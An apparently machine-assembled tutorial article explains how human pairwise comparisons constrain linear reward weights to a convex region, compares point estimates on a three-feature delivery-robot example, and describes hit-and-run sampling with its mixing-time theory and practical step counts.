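# Uniform sampling of the reward weights that fit human comparisons

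## From human comparisons to a region of reward weights

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns to act by trying things, receiving a number (the reward) for what it does, and shifting its behaviour towards whatever earns more. People find it hard to write the function that produces the reward by hand. Reward learning is the study of how to infer that function from evidence that people can give more easily. One common kind of evidence is a comparison, in which a person looks at two behaviours and says which is better.

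Usually, many reward functions fit all of a person's comparisons, but they can differ on behaviour the person never saw. Uniform sampling of the reward weights describes this set of functions by drawing many of them at random, so that any two parts of the set of equal size are equally likely to be drawn from. Defining the set and the size of its parts takes a little geometry.

### Features, weights and policies

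Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show why the reward function is hard to write. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and does not change lanes too often. Both could drive competently, but neither trusted himself to state how much weight each of these things should have relative to the others.

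In their model, a feature is a measured quantity of a behaviour, such as whether the car has just hit another one. The designer can list the features in a vector φ but cannot state the reward weights, which set how much each feature counts. These weights form a second vector, w, and the reward is the weighted sum w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … . More recently, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, turn the aims of a car journey into features such as trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars, with peak acceleration as a stand-in for collisions.

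A weighted sum is less crude than it sounds, because the reward only has to be linear in the weights and each feature can be any function of what happened, such as a square or a threshold. Shi and Knox also say they need this linearity because the geometry their method relies on makes no sense without it.

Most behaviours last for many steps. Adding up each feature over the steps gives a vector of feature totals, Φ, and since the reward at each step is linear, the total reward of the behaviour is w·Φ. Many researchers multiply later steps by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the distant future counts for less; this changes the totals and leaves the linearity alone. The same step works for a policy, a rule for acting, whose results may depend on chance. Abbeel and Ng move the weights outside the expectation E, the average over what might happen:

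E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·Φ(π)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and Φ(π) lists the expected total of each feature under policy π. These few totals are enough to compute the policy's value for any w, however complicated the policy is.

A delivery robot's reward might depend on three features: harm avoided, time saved and energy saved, each in some agreed unit. More of each is better, so no weight is negative. The robot's owner has to choose between two policies. Compared with policy B, policy A avoids one unit more harm, saves one unit less time and saves two units less energy, so the feature totals differ by (1, −1, −2). A's reward minus B's is therefore w₁ − w₂ − 2w₃. Whether this difference is positive depends on weights that the owner cannot state.

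### One comparison, one half-space

The owner can compare deliveries, though. Suppose the owner judges behaviour 1 to be better than behaviour 2, and suppose for now that the judgement follows the owner's true weights without error. Then

w·Φ₁ ≥ w·Φ₂

w·Φ₁ − w·Φ₂ ≥ 0

w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≥ 0

The difference d = Φ₁ − Φ₂ is a vector of known numbers, so the last line is a linear inequality in the unknown w. The weights that satisfy w·d = 0 form a flat surface through the origin, perpendicular to d, called a hyperplane (an ordinary plane in three dimensions). The weights that satisfy the inequality lie on this hyperplane or on the side towards which d points, a region called a half-space. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) derive it this way in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* for a person who chooses between two robot paths.

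The half-space depends only on the direction of d, so two quite different pairs of behaviours can yield the same one. Doubling every entry of d, for example, doesn't change the half-space. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), which models a group of people as voters with linear rewards, therefore records the direction of each comparison separately from its length. The length doesn't affect which weights fit, but it does affect methods that find weights by minimising a smooth training loss.

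With several comparisons, the weight vectors that fit are those that lie in every half-space. This intersection of half-spaces is convex, so every point on the line segment between two weight vectors that fit also fits. Because the surface bounding each half-space passes through the origin, the intersection is also a cone, meaning that if it contains a point w, it contains the whole ray from the origin through w.

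In the delivery example, the owner judges two pairs of deliveries. The deliveries in the first pair differ only in that one avoids one more unit of harm and the other saves one more unit of time. The owner prefers the safer one, which gives d = (1, −1, 0) and the constraint w₁ ≥ w₂. In the second pair, one delivery saves one more unit of time and the other saves one more unit of energy. The owner prefers to save time, which gives d = (0, 1, −1) and the constraint w₂ ≥ w₃. The two constraints and the requirement that no weight is negative define the cone w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0. Its three edges run from the origin through (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

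### Cutting the cone to a finite size

A cone is unbounded because whenever w fits the comparisons, 2w does too. The two agree on every comparison and on which policy is best, so the scale of the weights carries no information about preferences, at least when the answers contain no noise. But a uniform draw needs a region of finite size, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that a constant weighting over an unbounded set of rewards gives an integral that diverges. A normalisation is a rule that fixes the scale, and four kinds are in common use.

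The simplex is the set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. For three weights, it is a flat triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplex to remove the ambiguity of scale, and describes its set of rewards as a cone intersected with a simplex. The intersection is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides.

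A box limits each weight separately. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, let every weight range from −1 to 1 and call the region that fits their evidence the "consistent reward polytope". This box allows negative weights, which a designer needs if nobody knows beforehand whether a feature is good or bad. When a higher value of every feature is known to be better, the smaller box from 0 to 1 is enough, and Shi and Knox use it.

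A ball limits the weights jointly. Abbeel and Ng assume in their theory that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which defines a diamond shape with flat sides. In their program, they instead require the ordinary length of w to be at most 1. This ball is round, so the region it cuts from the cone has one curved face.

The unit sphere contains only the vectors of length 1. It is perhaps the most natural way to represent direction without scale. Shi and Knox set up the problem on it, as does *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026). The region is then a curved patch, which is not strictly a polytope.

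The simplex and the sphere contain one point for each direction, while the box and the ball contain a segment of every ray, starting from the zero vector, which fits every comparison because it gives all behaviours the same value. The four sets also spread their volume differently over the directions, which can change a conclusion about policies.

For the delivery robot, the simplex is a convenient normalisation. Dividing the vector along each of the cone's three edges by the sum of its entries gives the corners of a triangle, (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This triangle is the feasible region, the set of all reward weights that agree with both comparisons and with the normalisation. The six possible orderings of three weights by size divide the simplex into six triangles of equal area. The owner's answers leave only one of these, so the region is one sixth of the simplex.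 The first answer removes half of the simplex, and the second removes two thirds of what remains. The centroid of the region, its average point, is the average of the three corners, (11/18, 5/18, 2/18).

### Testing whether any weights fit

With three features one can draw the region on paper. With twenty features and a few hundred comparisons nobody can see whether it contains anything, and a linear program answers that question. A linear program is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, usually while making some linear quantity as large as possible; standard software solves very large ones. For reward weights on the simplex the list is short:

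w·dₖ ≥ 0 for every comparison k, wᵢ ≥ 0 for every feature i, and w₁ + w₂ + … = 1

If the solver finds a solution, the region is not empty. If none exists, no weighting of these features reproduces all the answers, either because the answers contradict one another or because the person cares about something missing from the feature list. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, value the approach because it takes the inequalities directly from the observed comparisons, without assuming a theory of how people make mistakes.

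Zero weights satisfy every inequality w·d ≥ 0, so the test is trivial unless it excludes them. A strictness margin ε does this by changing each inequality to w·d ≥ ε. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) has the same problem in a linear program of the same family, which looks for a reward that puts a set of whole policies in a required order. Its proof therefore requires a gap of at least ε between one policy and the next. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, set ε to 0.0001 in a system that learns weights between −1 and 1 from comparisons of imagined behaviours.

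The simplex already excludes the zero vector, but a margin also removes weights that turn a stated preference into a tie. At the corner (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), for example, both of the owner's comparisons are ties. A margin of ε on both comparisons replaces the triangle with a smaller one of the same shape, with sides shorter by the factor 1 − 3ε. At ε = 0.0001 this removes about 0.06 per cent of the area. At ε = 0.1 it removes 51 per cent, and above one third nothing is left. Before normalisation the size of ε would not matter, because any w that strictly satisfies both comparisons could be scaled up to meet the margin. After normalisation a large margin is a claim about how strongly the person feels, so a designer who wants only strict preferences should keep ε tiny.

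People also say that two behaviours are equally good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write this answer as an equation, w·d = 0. An equation is a far stronger constraint than an inequality because it keeps only the weights on the dividing surface. If the owner had called the first pair of deliveries a tie, the triangle would have shrunk to the edge between (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has length but no area. Wilde and colleagues extend the idea to a slider on which a person shows how much better one path is. In their noiseless model, any position between the ends gives an equation, and either end gives a tighter inequality than usual.

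Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from an expert's behaviour instead of from answers to questions, arrived at inequalities of this kind a quarter of a century ago. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing all the reward functions under which an observed policy is the best one. If the expert acts optimally, then in each state the expert's action must lead to a future at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. Value is linear in the rewards, so every action that the expert passes over gives one linear inequality. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the whole set as

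(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a

where r lists the reward of each state, P* and Pₐ hold the chances of moving between states under the expert's action and under action a, and (I − γP*)⁻¹ r is the value of each state. In effect the expert has answered a comparison in every state without anyone asking.

Ng and Russell saw that too many rewards fit. For instance, a reward that is the same in every state satisfies all the inequalities. They therefore chose the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from other policies, under a limit on the size of the rewards. Without that limit, the separation could grow indefinitely (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Their paper thus introduced both the full set of rewards that fit and the practice of reporting one of them.

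Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 16 by 16 squares with five possible actions, which gives 1,024 inequalities on 256 unknown rewards. The reward it chose had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (1 would mean the same direction, and a random reward would score about 0). The policy they computed from it matched the expert's on 94 per cent of the squares. The expert's policy is optimal under any reward that satisfies the inequalities, so the mismatches are presumably near-ties, and the loss on that grid looks small. But the test used the same environment that had produced the inequalities, where this optimality is guaranteed by construction.

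### One point from the region

Most methods still return a single weight vector, a point estimate. They differ in how they choose it, and the delivery example is small enough to compute each method's estimate exactly.

The simplest choice is whatever solution the feasibility program returns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this solution need not be unique. Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties, a solver may return a degenerate reward, which doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. Many solvers stop at a corner of the region. In the robot example, that corner could be any of three points, where policy A's lead over B is 1, 0 or −2/3. The owner would then deploy A, choose at random or deploy B, depending on which corner the software happens to return.

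A maximum-margin estimate makes ε as large as possible. It returns the weights that maximise t subject to w·dₖ ≥ t for every k, so that the tightest comparison holds by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng use it to find a reward under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. They bound the length of w, which makes the problem a quadratic program, the same one that a support vector machine, a standard classification tool, solves to separate two classes of points. In the delivery example, with the weights on the simplex, the estimate is (2/3, 1/3, 0). Both comparisons then hold with a margin of 1/3, and A leads by 1/3. The energy weight is zero, although neither comparison suggests that energy is worthless. A designer might reasonably require the same margin on the constraint w₃ ≥ 0 as well. The estimate is then (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and B leads by 1/6.

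The analytic centre stays away from all the walls at once. It is the point that minimises

−Σ log(slack of constraint i)

where the slack is the amount by which a point satisfies a constraint. The logarithm falls without limit as a slack approaches zero, so each wall pushes the point inwards. Shi and Knox use this centre to decide where the next question should cut the region. In the triangle, with one term for each of its three sides, the analytic centre coincides with the centroid, (11/18, 5/18, 2/18), and A leads by 1/9. The coincidence is special to regions as simple as a triangle. It also depends on how one writes the constraints down. The conditions w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0 follow from the others and cut nothing off, yet adding their logarithms to the sum moves the centre to (3/5, 3/10, 1/10). The centroid depends only on the region itself.

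Maximum likelihood, the usual choice in training language models from human feedback, starts from a different picture of the person. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that answers contain noise, and that the chance of preferring behaviour 1 rises smoothly with its lead in reward:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(w·Φ₁ − w·Φ₂), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A lead of 0 gives a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The estimate is the w that makes the recorded answers most probable, which is also the w that minimises the sum of −log P over those answers. Weights that contradict a comparison become less likely but never impossible, which helps when people answer by mistake.

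Scale did not affect the half-spaces, but it now measures how reliable the person is. If some weights satisfy every comparison strictly, multiplying them by a larger number always makes the answers more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum at finite weights. One must again fix the scale, and the estimate depends on the scale chosen. If the robot's weights sum to 1, the most likely vector is the corner (1, 0, 0), which makes the first answer as probable as this scale allows and gives the second a probability of 1/2. If they sum to 10, the estimate, rescaled to a sum of 1, is about (0.69, 0.31, 0). As the sum grows, the rescaled estimate approaches the maximum-margin point (2/3, 1/3, 0). The owner's two answers do not determine which scale to use. Kim, Zhang and colleagues also construct a case in which maximum likelihood fails to find the best policy but linear constraints find it.

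| Estimate for the delivery robot | Weights | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible solution at a corner | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Feasible solution at a corner | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0 |
| Feasible solution at a corner | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −2/3 |
| Maximum margin on the comparisons | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1/3 |
| Maximum margin, w₃ ≥ 0 included | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | −1/6 |
| Analytic centre, three sides only | (11/18, 5/18, 2/18) | 1/9 |
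| Analytic centre, redundant constraints included | (3/5, 3/10, 1/10) | 1/10 |
| Maximum likelihood, weights sum to 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

Every row of the table is consistent with both of the owner's answers, but the rows lead to different choices of policy to deploy. If a designer keeps a single point and discards the rest of the region, someone who receives only that point cannot tell that the others exist.

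If every weight vector in the region prefers the same policy, any of them will serve. Ambiguity about the reward is a problem when it changes the decision, and more evidence of the same kind may not resolve it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* repeats an observation from the field's beginnings that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Lazzati and Metelli add that the remaining rewards can call for different policies once the environment changes. They call a method that plans with an arbitrary reward from the set "best-case", since it succeeds if that reward happens to be the true one. They contrast it with planning for the worst reward in the set, which they consider potentially too conservative, and with averaging over the set.

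In an example from Huang and colleagues, an expert takes the top of two routes, which earns 100 under one set of weights and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. If the expert may fall short of the best possible result by up to 25, both sets of weights are consistent with the expert's choice. A designer who keeps only the first set sends the robot along the top route and risks earning 70 instead of the certain 90 from the bottom route.

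An estimate of the reward weights can be exactly right even when the comparisons leave the weights very uncertain. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* describes a learner that has received a single comparison, whose difference vector points along the true weights. The weights that fit this comparison fill half of the sphere, and by symmetry their average points in the true direction, so a score based on that average is a perfect 1.0. But with three features, the weights in that half have an average cosine similarity of only 0.5 to the true weights, and some are at right angles to them.

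## Drawing uniform samples with hit-and-run

To report the whole region instead of one point, a designer has to draw weight vectors uniformly from it. This is easy when the region is a triangle, but with twenty features and a few hundred comparisons, it can have too many corners to list, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute its exact volume. Hit-and-run avoids both problems with a random walk that stays inside the region. At each step it picks a random direction, finds the two points where the line through the current point in that direction crosses the boundary, and jumps to a uniformly random point between them. It needs only the list of inequalities that define the region.

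*Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run* (Kook and Vempala, 2026) traces the method to two independent papers, by Boneh and Golan in 1979 and by Smith in 1984. *Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation for simulation-based multiple criteria decision analysis* (Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues, 2013) applies it to preference weights. Multiple criteria decision analysis ranks options by a weighted sum of scores, and it has the same problem as the one here. A decision maker supplies linear inequalities on the weights, and the analyst treats every weight vector that satisfies them as equally likely.

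### Preparing the region

The first task is to remove redundant constraints, those that the others already imply, such as w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0 for the delivery robot. A constraint w·d ≥ 0 is redundant if the smallest value of w·d that the remaining constraints allow, which a linear program can find, is zero or more. Unlike the analytic centre, the distribution of hit-and-run's draws does not depend on redundant constraints, so removing them only makes each step faster.

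The walk also needs a starting point strictly inside the region. Most lines through a corner touch the region only at that corner, so most steps from there would leave the walk where it is. The R package hitandrun, described in van Valkenhoef and Tervonen's *"Hit and Run" and "Shake and Bake" for Sampling Uniformly*, finds a starting point by solving a linear program that maximizes the smallest slack. For the robot this gives (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), one of the maximum-margin estimates. That estimate favoured policy B, but starting there does not affect the result if the walk runs long enough. If the largest achievable slack is zero, the region has no interior, and the analyst should check whether some of the inequalities together imply an equation.

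Van Valkenhoef, Tervonen and Postmus (2014), in *Notes on 'hit-and-run enables efficient weight generation'*, report that one of the 2013 paper's methods for choosing a starting point was flawed, and replace it with one that always gives an interior point. The package can also start from the average of the corners, which its manual calls the centroid. The average of the corners is the centroid of a triangle, but not of polytopes in general, because a cluster of corners at one end pulls the average that way even if most of the volume lies elsewhere. The average is still a good starting point.

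Weights that must sum to 1 lie on a flat surface with one dimension fewer than there are features. Call the number of features n and the dimension of the region m, so that m = n − 1 on the simplex. A direction drawn at random in all n dimensions almost always points off this surface. The remedy is a change of basis,

w = w₀ + Bx

where w₀ is any point on the surface, x is a vector of m free coordinates, and the columns of B are m perpendicular directions of length 1 whose entries each sum to 0. For three features the columns can be (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6. Each constraint w·d ≥ 0 becomes a linear inequality in x, and the walk takes place in x. The map from x to w multiplies all areas by the same factor, so uniform draws of x give uniform draws of w.

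Van Valkenhoef and colleagues extended the change of basis to any set of linear equations, so an analyst can combine exact statements with inequalities. For example, when a tie reduces the robot's triangle to one of its edges, one hit-and-run step gives an exact uniform draw from that edge.

A box or a ball requires no change of basis, but finding where a chord meets the ball's curved surface requires solving a quadratic equation. To sample directions on the unit sphere, one can draw points from the part of the ball inside the cone and divide each by its length.

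### One step of the walk

Each step has four parts.

1. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution and subtract their mean from each. The result is a vector u whose entries sum to 0 and whose direction is uniformly random within the surface. (This is equivalent to drawing a direction for x.)
2. For each constraint w·d ≥ 0, compute the slack s = w·d and the rate r = u·d at which the slack changes along the line. The constraint holds at w + tu as long as s + tr ≥ 0.
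3. Compute the ratio −s/r for each constraint. The largest ratio among constraints with positive r is the lower end of the chord, and the smallest among those with negative r is the upper end.
4. Draw t uniformly between the two ends and move to w + tu.

Suppose the robot's walk is at the centroid, (11/18, 5/18, 2/18), and the three normal draws are 1.3, −0.7 and 0.3. Subtracting their mean, 0.3, from each draw gives u = (1, −1, 0). Moving in this direction raises the harm weight, lowers the time weight by the same amount, and leaves the energy weight fixed.

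| Constraint | Slack at the centroid | Rate along u | Limit on t |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ ≥ w₂ | 1/3 | 2 | t ≥ −1/6 |
| w₂ ≥ w₃ | 1/6 | −1 | t ≤ 1/6 |
| w₃ ≥ 0 | 1/9 | 0 | none |

The chord runs from t = −1/6 to t = 1/6. If the random number generator returns 0.8, the walk moves to the point 80 per cent of the way along it, at t = −1/6 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.1, where the weights are (0.711, 0.178, 0.111). Policy A's lead over policy B rises from 0.111 to 0.311. Any random number below 1/3 would have led to weights under which B is better.

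Computing the rates takes almost all the time, because each constraint requires n multiplications. With 20 features and 300 constraints, that is 6,000 multiplications, which take a few microseconds on an ordinary computer. The new slacks are s + tr, so updating them takes almost no computation, but recomputing them from w now and then keeps rounding errors from building up. The same procedure can sample a non-uniform distribution if part 4 draws t in proportion to the density along the chord.

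### Why the draws become uniform

The argument rests on a symmetry. Suppose the walk is at w, and consider a small patch around another point v. The further away the patch is, the fewer directions lead to it, and the share of directions falls as |v − w|^(m−1), just as the apparent size of a distant object shrinks. Once the line is fixed, the chance of stopping in the patch is inversely proportional to the length ℓ of the chord through the two points. Lovász and Vempala (2005), in *Hit-and-Run from a Corner*, write the resulting density as

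p(w → v) = 2 / (S · ℓ · |v − w|^(m−1))

where S is the surface area of the unit ball in m dimensions. The factor 2 is there because u and −u give the same line.

Swapping w and v doesn't change the result of this formula, because the chord and the distance stay the same. In the robot's step, the chord was √2/3 long and the jump was √2/10 long, so the density is 15/π, about 4.8, in both directions.

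Suppose the walk's position is already uniform. Two small patches of equal size are then equally likely to contain it, and by the symmetry the chance of moving from the first to the second equals the chance of moving back. These moves balance for every pair of patches, so no patch gains or loses probability and the position is still uniform after the step. This means the uniform distribution is stationary, which Smith proved in 1984.

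The walk must also converge to this distribution from any starting point. It does so because the region is convex. The segment between any two interior points lies inside the region, so a single step can reach any part of the region, and repeated steps gradually erase the influence of the starting point.

### How many steps the theory requires

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the walk's position is close to uniformly distributed. Chen and Eldan (2022), in *Hit-and-run mixing via localization schemes*, measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same part of the region. This measure is convenient for comparing policies because, if the distance is 0.01, the chance that a draw favours policy A is within one percentage point of the share of the region where A is better.

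The known bounds depend on the walk's start and the region's shape. A start is M-warm if the walk's initial position is drawn from a density that is nowhere more than M times the uniform density. For example, a uniform draw from one tenth of the region is a 10-warm start. A region is isotropic if a uniform draw from it has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. A shift and a linear map can make any region with an interior isotropic. The robot's triangle is not isotropic, since a uniform draw from it has a standard deviation of about 0.175 in the widest direction and 0.079 in the narrowest.

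Lovász (1999) showed in *Hit-and-run mixes fast* that if a region contains a ball of radius r and lies inside a ball of radius R, the walk mixes from a warm start in about m²R²/r² steps, up to logarithmic factors. He also showed that no better bound in terms of m, R and r is possible.

Kook and Vempala give the example of a cylinder of length 2R whose cross-section is a ball of radius 1. When the dimension m is large, most of a ball's volume lies within about 1/m of its surface, so a typical chord is about 1/√m long. Only about 1/√m of that length is along the cylinder's axis, so each step moves the walk along the axis by roughly 1/m. The steps go back and forth at random, so covering a distance R takes about (mR)² steps.

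Lovász and Vempala reduced the dependence on M and on the permitted error ε to a logarithm. Their theorem guarantees a distance below ε after

10¹⁰ · (m²R²/r²) · ln(M/ε)

steps. For the robot's triangle R/r is about 2.7, and with M = 2 and ε = 0.01 the formula gives 1.6 trillion steps, although two random numbers are enough to draw an exact sample from a triangle. The theorem is useful for how the cost grows, and hopeless as a setting for software.

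They also proved that the walk mixes from any single interior point, which no earlier walk was known to do. The ball walk, which proposes a point in a small ball around the current one and stays where it is if the proposal falls outside, can take exponentially many steps to leave the tip of a cone. Hit-and-run gradually leaves the tip because its steps lengthen as the cone widens.

A single starting point is not M-warm for any M, because the uniform distribution gives it probability zero. Lovász and Vempala therefore take one step and treat the resulting distribution as the start. This multiplies the bound by roughly m, to 10¹¹ · (m³R²/r²) · ln(R/(dε)), where d is the distance from the starting point to the nearest wall. The bound is 35 trillion steps when the walk starts at the centroid of the robot's triangle.

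For a nearly isotropic region, R/r is about √m, so these results give roughly m³ steps from a warm start and m⁴ from a point. Chen and Eldan were the first to reduce the warm-start figure to about m², but their bound includes a factor of (M/ε)¹¹, which is about 2 × 10²⁵ at M = 2 and ε = 0.01. In August 2026, Zhang's *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* replaced that factor with ln³(M/ε), which is about 150 for the same values. Zhang notes that the result covers only warm starts and does not replace the guarantee for a single point.

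Kook and Vempala reached m² in the same month by another route. They bounded the spectral gap, which is the fraction of the remaining error that each step is certain to remove, in a suitable measure of error. For a region that contains a ball of radius 1, the gap is at least of order

1/(m² · C)

Here C is the region's Poincaré constant, the smallest number for which every smooth function on the region has a variance of at most C times its average squared slope. C is large for regions with a bottleneck and for long regions, where a function can change slowly and still differ a great deal between the two ends.

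In 1995 Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured that C cannot be large for an isotropic region, or geometrically, that flat cuts are, up to a constant factor, the worst bottlenecks a convex region can have in any number of dimensions. Kook and Vempala had to allow for an extra factor of ln m in their step count, and Zhang for one of about √(ln m), because the conjecture was still unproven when they wrote.

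The conjecture is now a theorem. *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026) counts three proofs of the general case in October 2026. One is by Song and Zhang, and another is in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* by Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), who credit ChatGPT with most of the proof's ideas. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an explicit bound of C ≤ 25 for every isotropic region.

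The direct improvement is small, since ln m is only about 4 for 64 features and matters little beside constants that nobody has computed. The result is more useful for what it implies about the region's shape. Up to a constant factor, C equals the variance of a uniform draw in the region's widest direction, so a region that spreads evenly in all directions cannot have a bottleneck that slows the walk.

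These results do not guarantee m² steps when the designer starts from a single point returned by a linear program. *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* (Banerjee, Bal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of steps from an interior point is roughly m · ln(R/d) divided by the spectral gap. Combined with Kook and Vempala's gap and the proved conjecture, this implies about m³ steps for an isotropic region, up to logarithms, compared with m⁴ from the older result. A designer who adds comparisons one at a time can often avoid this cold start. If earlier draws were uniform on the old region, those that satisfy the new comparison are uniform on the smaller region, and any of them is an ideal starting point.

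### How many steps to run in practice

Banerjee and colleagues observe that practical tools run hit-and-run for a fixed number of steps because the proven step counts are prohibitively large. The usual rule for preference weights comes from computational tests by Tervonen and colleagues, who kept one position in every (n − 1)³ (known as thinning) and found that these behaved like independent uniform draws. The R package has a slightly different default, ln(m + 1)/4 · m³, rounded up.

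| Features | Steps per kept draw, (n − 1)³ | Steps per kept draw, package default | Steps for 9,200 kept draws, (n − 1)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 73,600 |
| 10 | 729 | 420 | 6.7 million |
| 20 | 6,859 | 5,137 | 63 million |
| 64 | 250,047 | 259,980 | 2.3 billion |

The cubic growth matches the theory for an isotropic region and a single starting point, but without the theory's enormous constant. For 64 features and 300 comparisons, the sampling in the last row takes about an hour and a half on a machine that does ten billion multiplications a second. For 4,096 weights, a plausible size for the last layer of a neural reward model, the rule gives 69 billion steps for each kept draw.

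The rule depends only on the number of features, but in every theorem above the region's shape matters too. Tervonen and colleagues tested the rule on problems of the size decision analysts meet in practice. A long run of comparisons can leave a much thinner region, for instance by fixing the ratio of two weights almost exactly while giving no information about a third. The rule is therefore a reasonable default, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

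In a flat region that is 1 unit long and 0.01 wide, a chord can cover more than half the length only if it lies within about 1.15 degrees of the long axis, which is true of no more than about one direction in eighty. All other steps move the walk across the strip without taking it far, and directions that allow long steps become much rarer in higher dimensions.

Rounding fixes this problem. One runs the walk for a while, computes the covariance matrix of its positions, and applies the linear map that turns this matrix into the identity. In the new coordinates, the strip is about as wide as it is long, and most chords cross a good part of it. The map multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so uniform draws remain uniform when one maps them back. If the region is very thin, the first run may not explore it properly and its covariance will then be wrong, so it is sensible to repeat the procedure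 until the covariance stops changing.

Autocorrelation, the correlation between a quantity at one step and the same quantity k steps later, shows whether the spacing is wide enough. Tervonen and colleagues found it a suitable measure of convergence. If ρₖ is the correlation at distance k, then N successive positions carry as much information about the average of that quantity as

N / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …)

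independent draws. If the correlation starts at 0.9 and falls by a tenth with every further step, the denominator is 19, so 19 steps are worth one independent draw. The quantity to watch is the one the designer wants to report, such as A's lead over B. Individual weights can settle quickly while some combination of them is still drifting.

Because of hit-and-run's symmetry, averaging over all positions is at least as accurate as averaging over a thinned subset. Thinning is still useful because it saves memory and yields a list of nearly independent weight vectors that a designer can reuse, which matters when evaluating each one means computing a new policy.

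How many independent draws are enough depends on the accuracy the designer wants, and not on the number of features. Suppose policy B is better in a share p of the region, with p near 40 per cent. The share among N draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. To make that one percentage point,

N = 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.01² ≈ 9,200

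An accuracy of five points takes only about 370 draws, which is enough to tell 40 per cent from an even split.

It also helps to run several walks from scattered starting points. The R package can generate these points by giving the slacks random weights before it maximises the smallest. If the walks' averages differ by more than their internal variation explains, at least one walk has not run long enough, and the package lets the analyst continue it from where it stopped. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since walks that start in the same part of a thin region may agree only because none has left it. It is best to discard the early positions, which still depend on where the walk started.

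### When another sampler is better

The robot's owner can draw exact uniform samples without hit-and-run. If n − 1 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 are sorted, the gaps between 0, the sorted numbers and 1 are a uniform draw from the whole simplex. With three weights, for example, the numbers 0.3 and 0.8 give gaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Sorted in descending order, these become (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a uniform draw from the region w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0, because the six possible orderings divide the simplex into equal parts. This method works whenever the comparisons rank all the weights from largest to smallest. It is also a good test of a new hit-and-run program, whose draws should have the same averages.

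Rejection sampling draws from a larger set that is easy to sample and discards the draws that violate a comparison. The remaining draws are exactly uniform and independent, so there is no convergence to check. For the robot, one in six draws from the simplex is kept. If each useful comparison halves the region, ten comparisons leave one draw in 1,024, and twenty leave about one in a million. *DBSOP* (2022) puts the practical limit at about eight dimensions, but the fraction of draws kept matters more than the dimension. With 64 features and three comparisons, rejection from the simplex is still likely to be the best method.

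*DBSOP* itself uses exact triangulation. It lists the corners of the polytope, divides the polytope into simplices, picks one with probability proportional to its volume, and draws a uniform point inside it. After the division, each draw takes very little computation, so the method suits small problems that need many draws from one region. But the number of simplices can grow as fast as m!, and in ten dimensions the program used 31 of the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory.

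Coordinate hit-and-run moves along one coordinate axis at a time. Turchin introduced it in 1971, before either of the papers on random directions. The rates along an axis are one column of the constraint matrix, so each step takes about one multiplication per constraint instead of n. Kook and Vempala's bound on the number of steps is larger by a factor of m, which cancels the saving in the worst case, but real regions can need fewer steps. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Tale of Two Walks* that on the plain simplex the method mixes in about m · ln m steps from any start.

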